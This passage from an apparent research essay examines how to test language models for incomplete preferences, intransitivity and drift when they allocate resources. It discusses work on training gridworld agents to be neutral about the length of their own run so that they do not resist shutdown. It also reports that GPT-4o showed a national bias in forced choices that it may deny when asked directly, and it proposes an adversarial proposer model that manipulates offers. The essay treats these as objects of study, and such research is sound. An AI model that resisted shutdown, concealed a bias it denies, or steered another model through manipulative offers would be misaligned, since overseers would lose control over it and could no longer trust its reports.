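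Offering a model three options can also show whether it is indifferent between two of them or has a gap in its ranking. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that Eliaz and Ok weakened a standard consistency condition in 2006 so that choices could reveal an incomplete preference. Suppose a model can choose among $3,000, $3,100 and the car. If it is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should always take $3,100. If there is a gap, it may sometimes take the car but should never take $3,000. This test is easier to run on a language model than on people because researchers can repeat the question many times without the model remembering its earlier answers. They would still have to vary the order of the options to distinguish a gap from a habit of picking a certain position.

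### Later tests of completeness and transitivity

Later studies measure completeness in ways that cannot detect a gap either. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) counts both answers of "incomparable" and answers that change with the order of the options as violations, so its score mixes considered gaps with position effects. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, define completeness as the probability that a model answers with one of the labels on the menu, so a model that chose at random between "A" and "B" would get a perfect score.

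Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option to another position, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model favoured it. These effects changed choices mainly when a model was close to indifferent. A proposer could therefore influence a system through the layout of a menu as well as the order of offers. Copies of the same model could also make different choices if they saw the options in different positions.

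Transitivity also depends on the task. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models as judges of long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Forced choices can form a cycle even if the underlying ranking is transitive. If a planner ranks A above C but can't rank B against either, and it tosses a coin whenever it can't rank a pair, its three choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time. A very low rate of cycles could mean that a model's ranking has few such gaps or that the model settles them consistently.

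*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes describing a model by several rankings instead of one. This resembles using a range of welfare weights, each of which gives its own ranking. But a model may switch between rankings from one question to the next without having concluded that all of them are reasonable.

A system may also have to respect gaps in a ranking that other people give it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, received lists of preferences, some of them incomplete, and had to answer questions that the lists did not always settle. A ministry that gives a model a range of weights could use similar questions to check whether the model reports an unranked pair of options as unranked.

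The model might instead use its own weights to rank the pair. From GPT-4o's forced choices, Mazeika and colleagues inferred that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although such a model may deny favouring either country when asked directly. The evidence comes from hypothetical questions to a model that has since been replaced, but it is still a good reason to state the weight explicitly and check the system's choices against it. Training might help, since Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to adopt chosen attitudes to risk and its choices closely matched the targets.

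### Training a system to have gaps

Some researchers want to train AI systems to have incomplete preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues on agents that do not resist being shut down. They want an agent to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that it has no reason to lengthen or shorten its own run. They trained agents in gridworlds, which are simple simulations on a grid of squares, with a reward designed to make the agents choose randomly among the available lengths.

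The agents scored close to the maximum on Neutrality, which measures how evenly they choose among lengths, and Usefulness, which measures how well they pursue their goal given a length. But an agent that is indifferent between lengths could also choose randomly. There is stronger evidence for a gap in its preferences if it keeps choosing randomly when one length offers a slightly larger reward. Random choice is not enough for allocating resources, because a planner that makes a new random choice at every gap can end up with an outcome that is worse for everyone. It would have to learn to choose among whole plans, or to remember how it settled earlier gaps.

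### How to test for drift

None of these experiments measures whether a model drifts in an allocation task. Mazeika and colleagues came closest when they checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed their preferences if the question came after long software-engineering records. The preferences remained stable, but the records were unrelated to the choices, so they contained no options the models had already rejected.

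A direct test could use A, B and C. The researchers would first tell a model that a unit of welfare for one person counts between half and twice as much as a unit for the other. They would check with separate questions, small improvements and reversed orders that it treats B as unranked against A and C but ranks A above C. Then they would compare two groups of runs:

- In the first group, the model starts with A, may exchange it for B, and if it does so may exchange B for C.
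- In the second, the model starts with B, never has access to A, and may exchange B for C.

In runs that reach B, the model faces the same final choice in both groups. If it accepts C equally often in both, having given up A does not affect its choice. It is using its history if it accepts C less often after giving up A. A further version would replace C with (11, 9.2), which is unranked against both A and B. A model that also refuses this option may simply be avoiding a second exchange.

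The main result would be the share of runs in the first group that end with C. A model that accepted each exchange half the time, without considering the past, would end with C in 25% of runs. With 400 runs, the standard error of this rate would be about two percentage points. The researchers could vary what the model is given by showing it the full history, only its current allocation, a list of rejected allocations, or an instruction to use a weight of 1/2 throughout. They could also tell some models about the second offer in advance to measure the effect of foresight.

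The same materials could be used to test for the other failures. One copy of the model could choose between A and B and another between B and C, with the benefits added together, and the researchers would count how often the result was (12, 22). A second model could also act as the proposer, rewarded for getting the first to accept B and free to repeat, reorder or withhold offers. Counting dominated outcomes would not reveal the problem here, so the researchers would also have to compare how often the first model ends up with B when the proposer controls the offers and when they come in random order.
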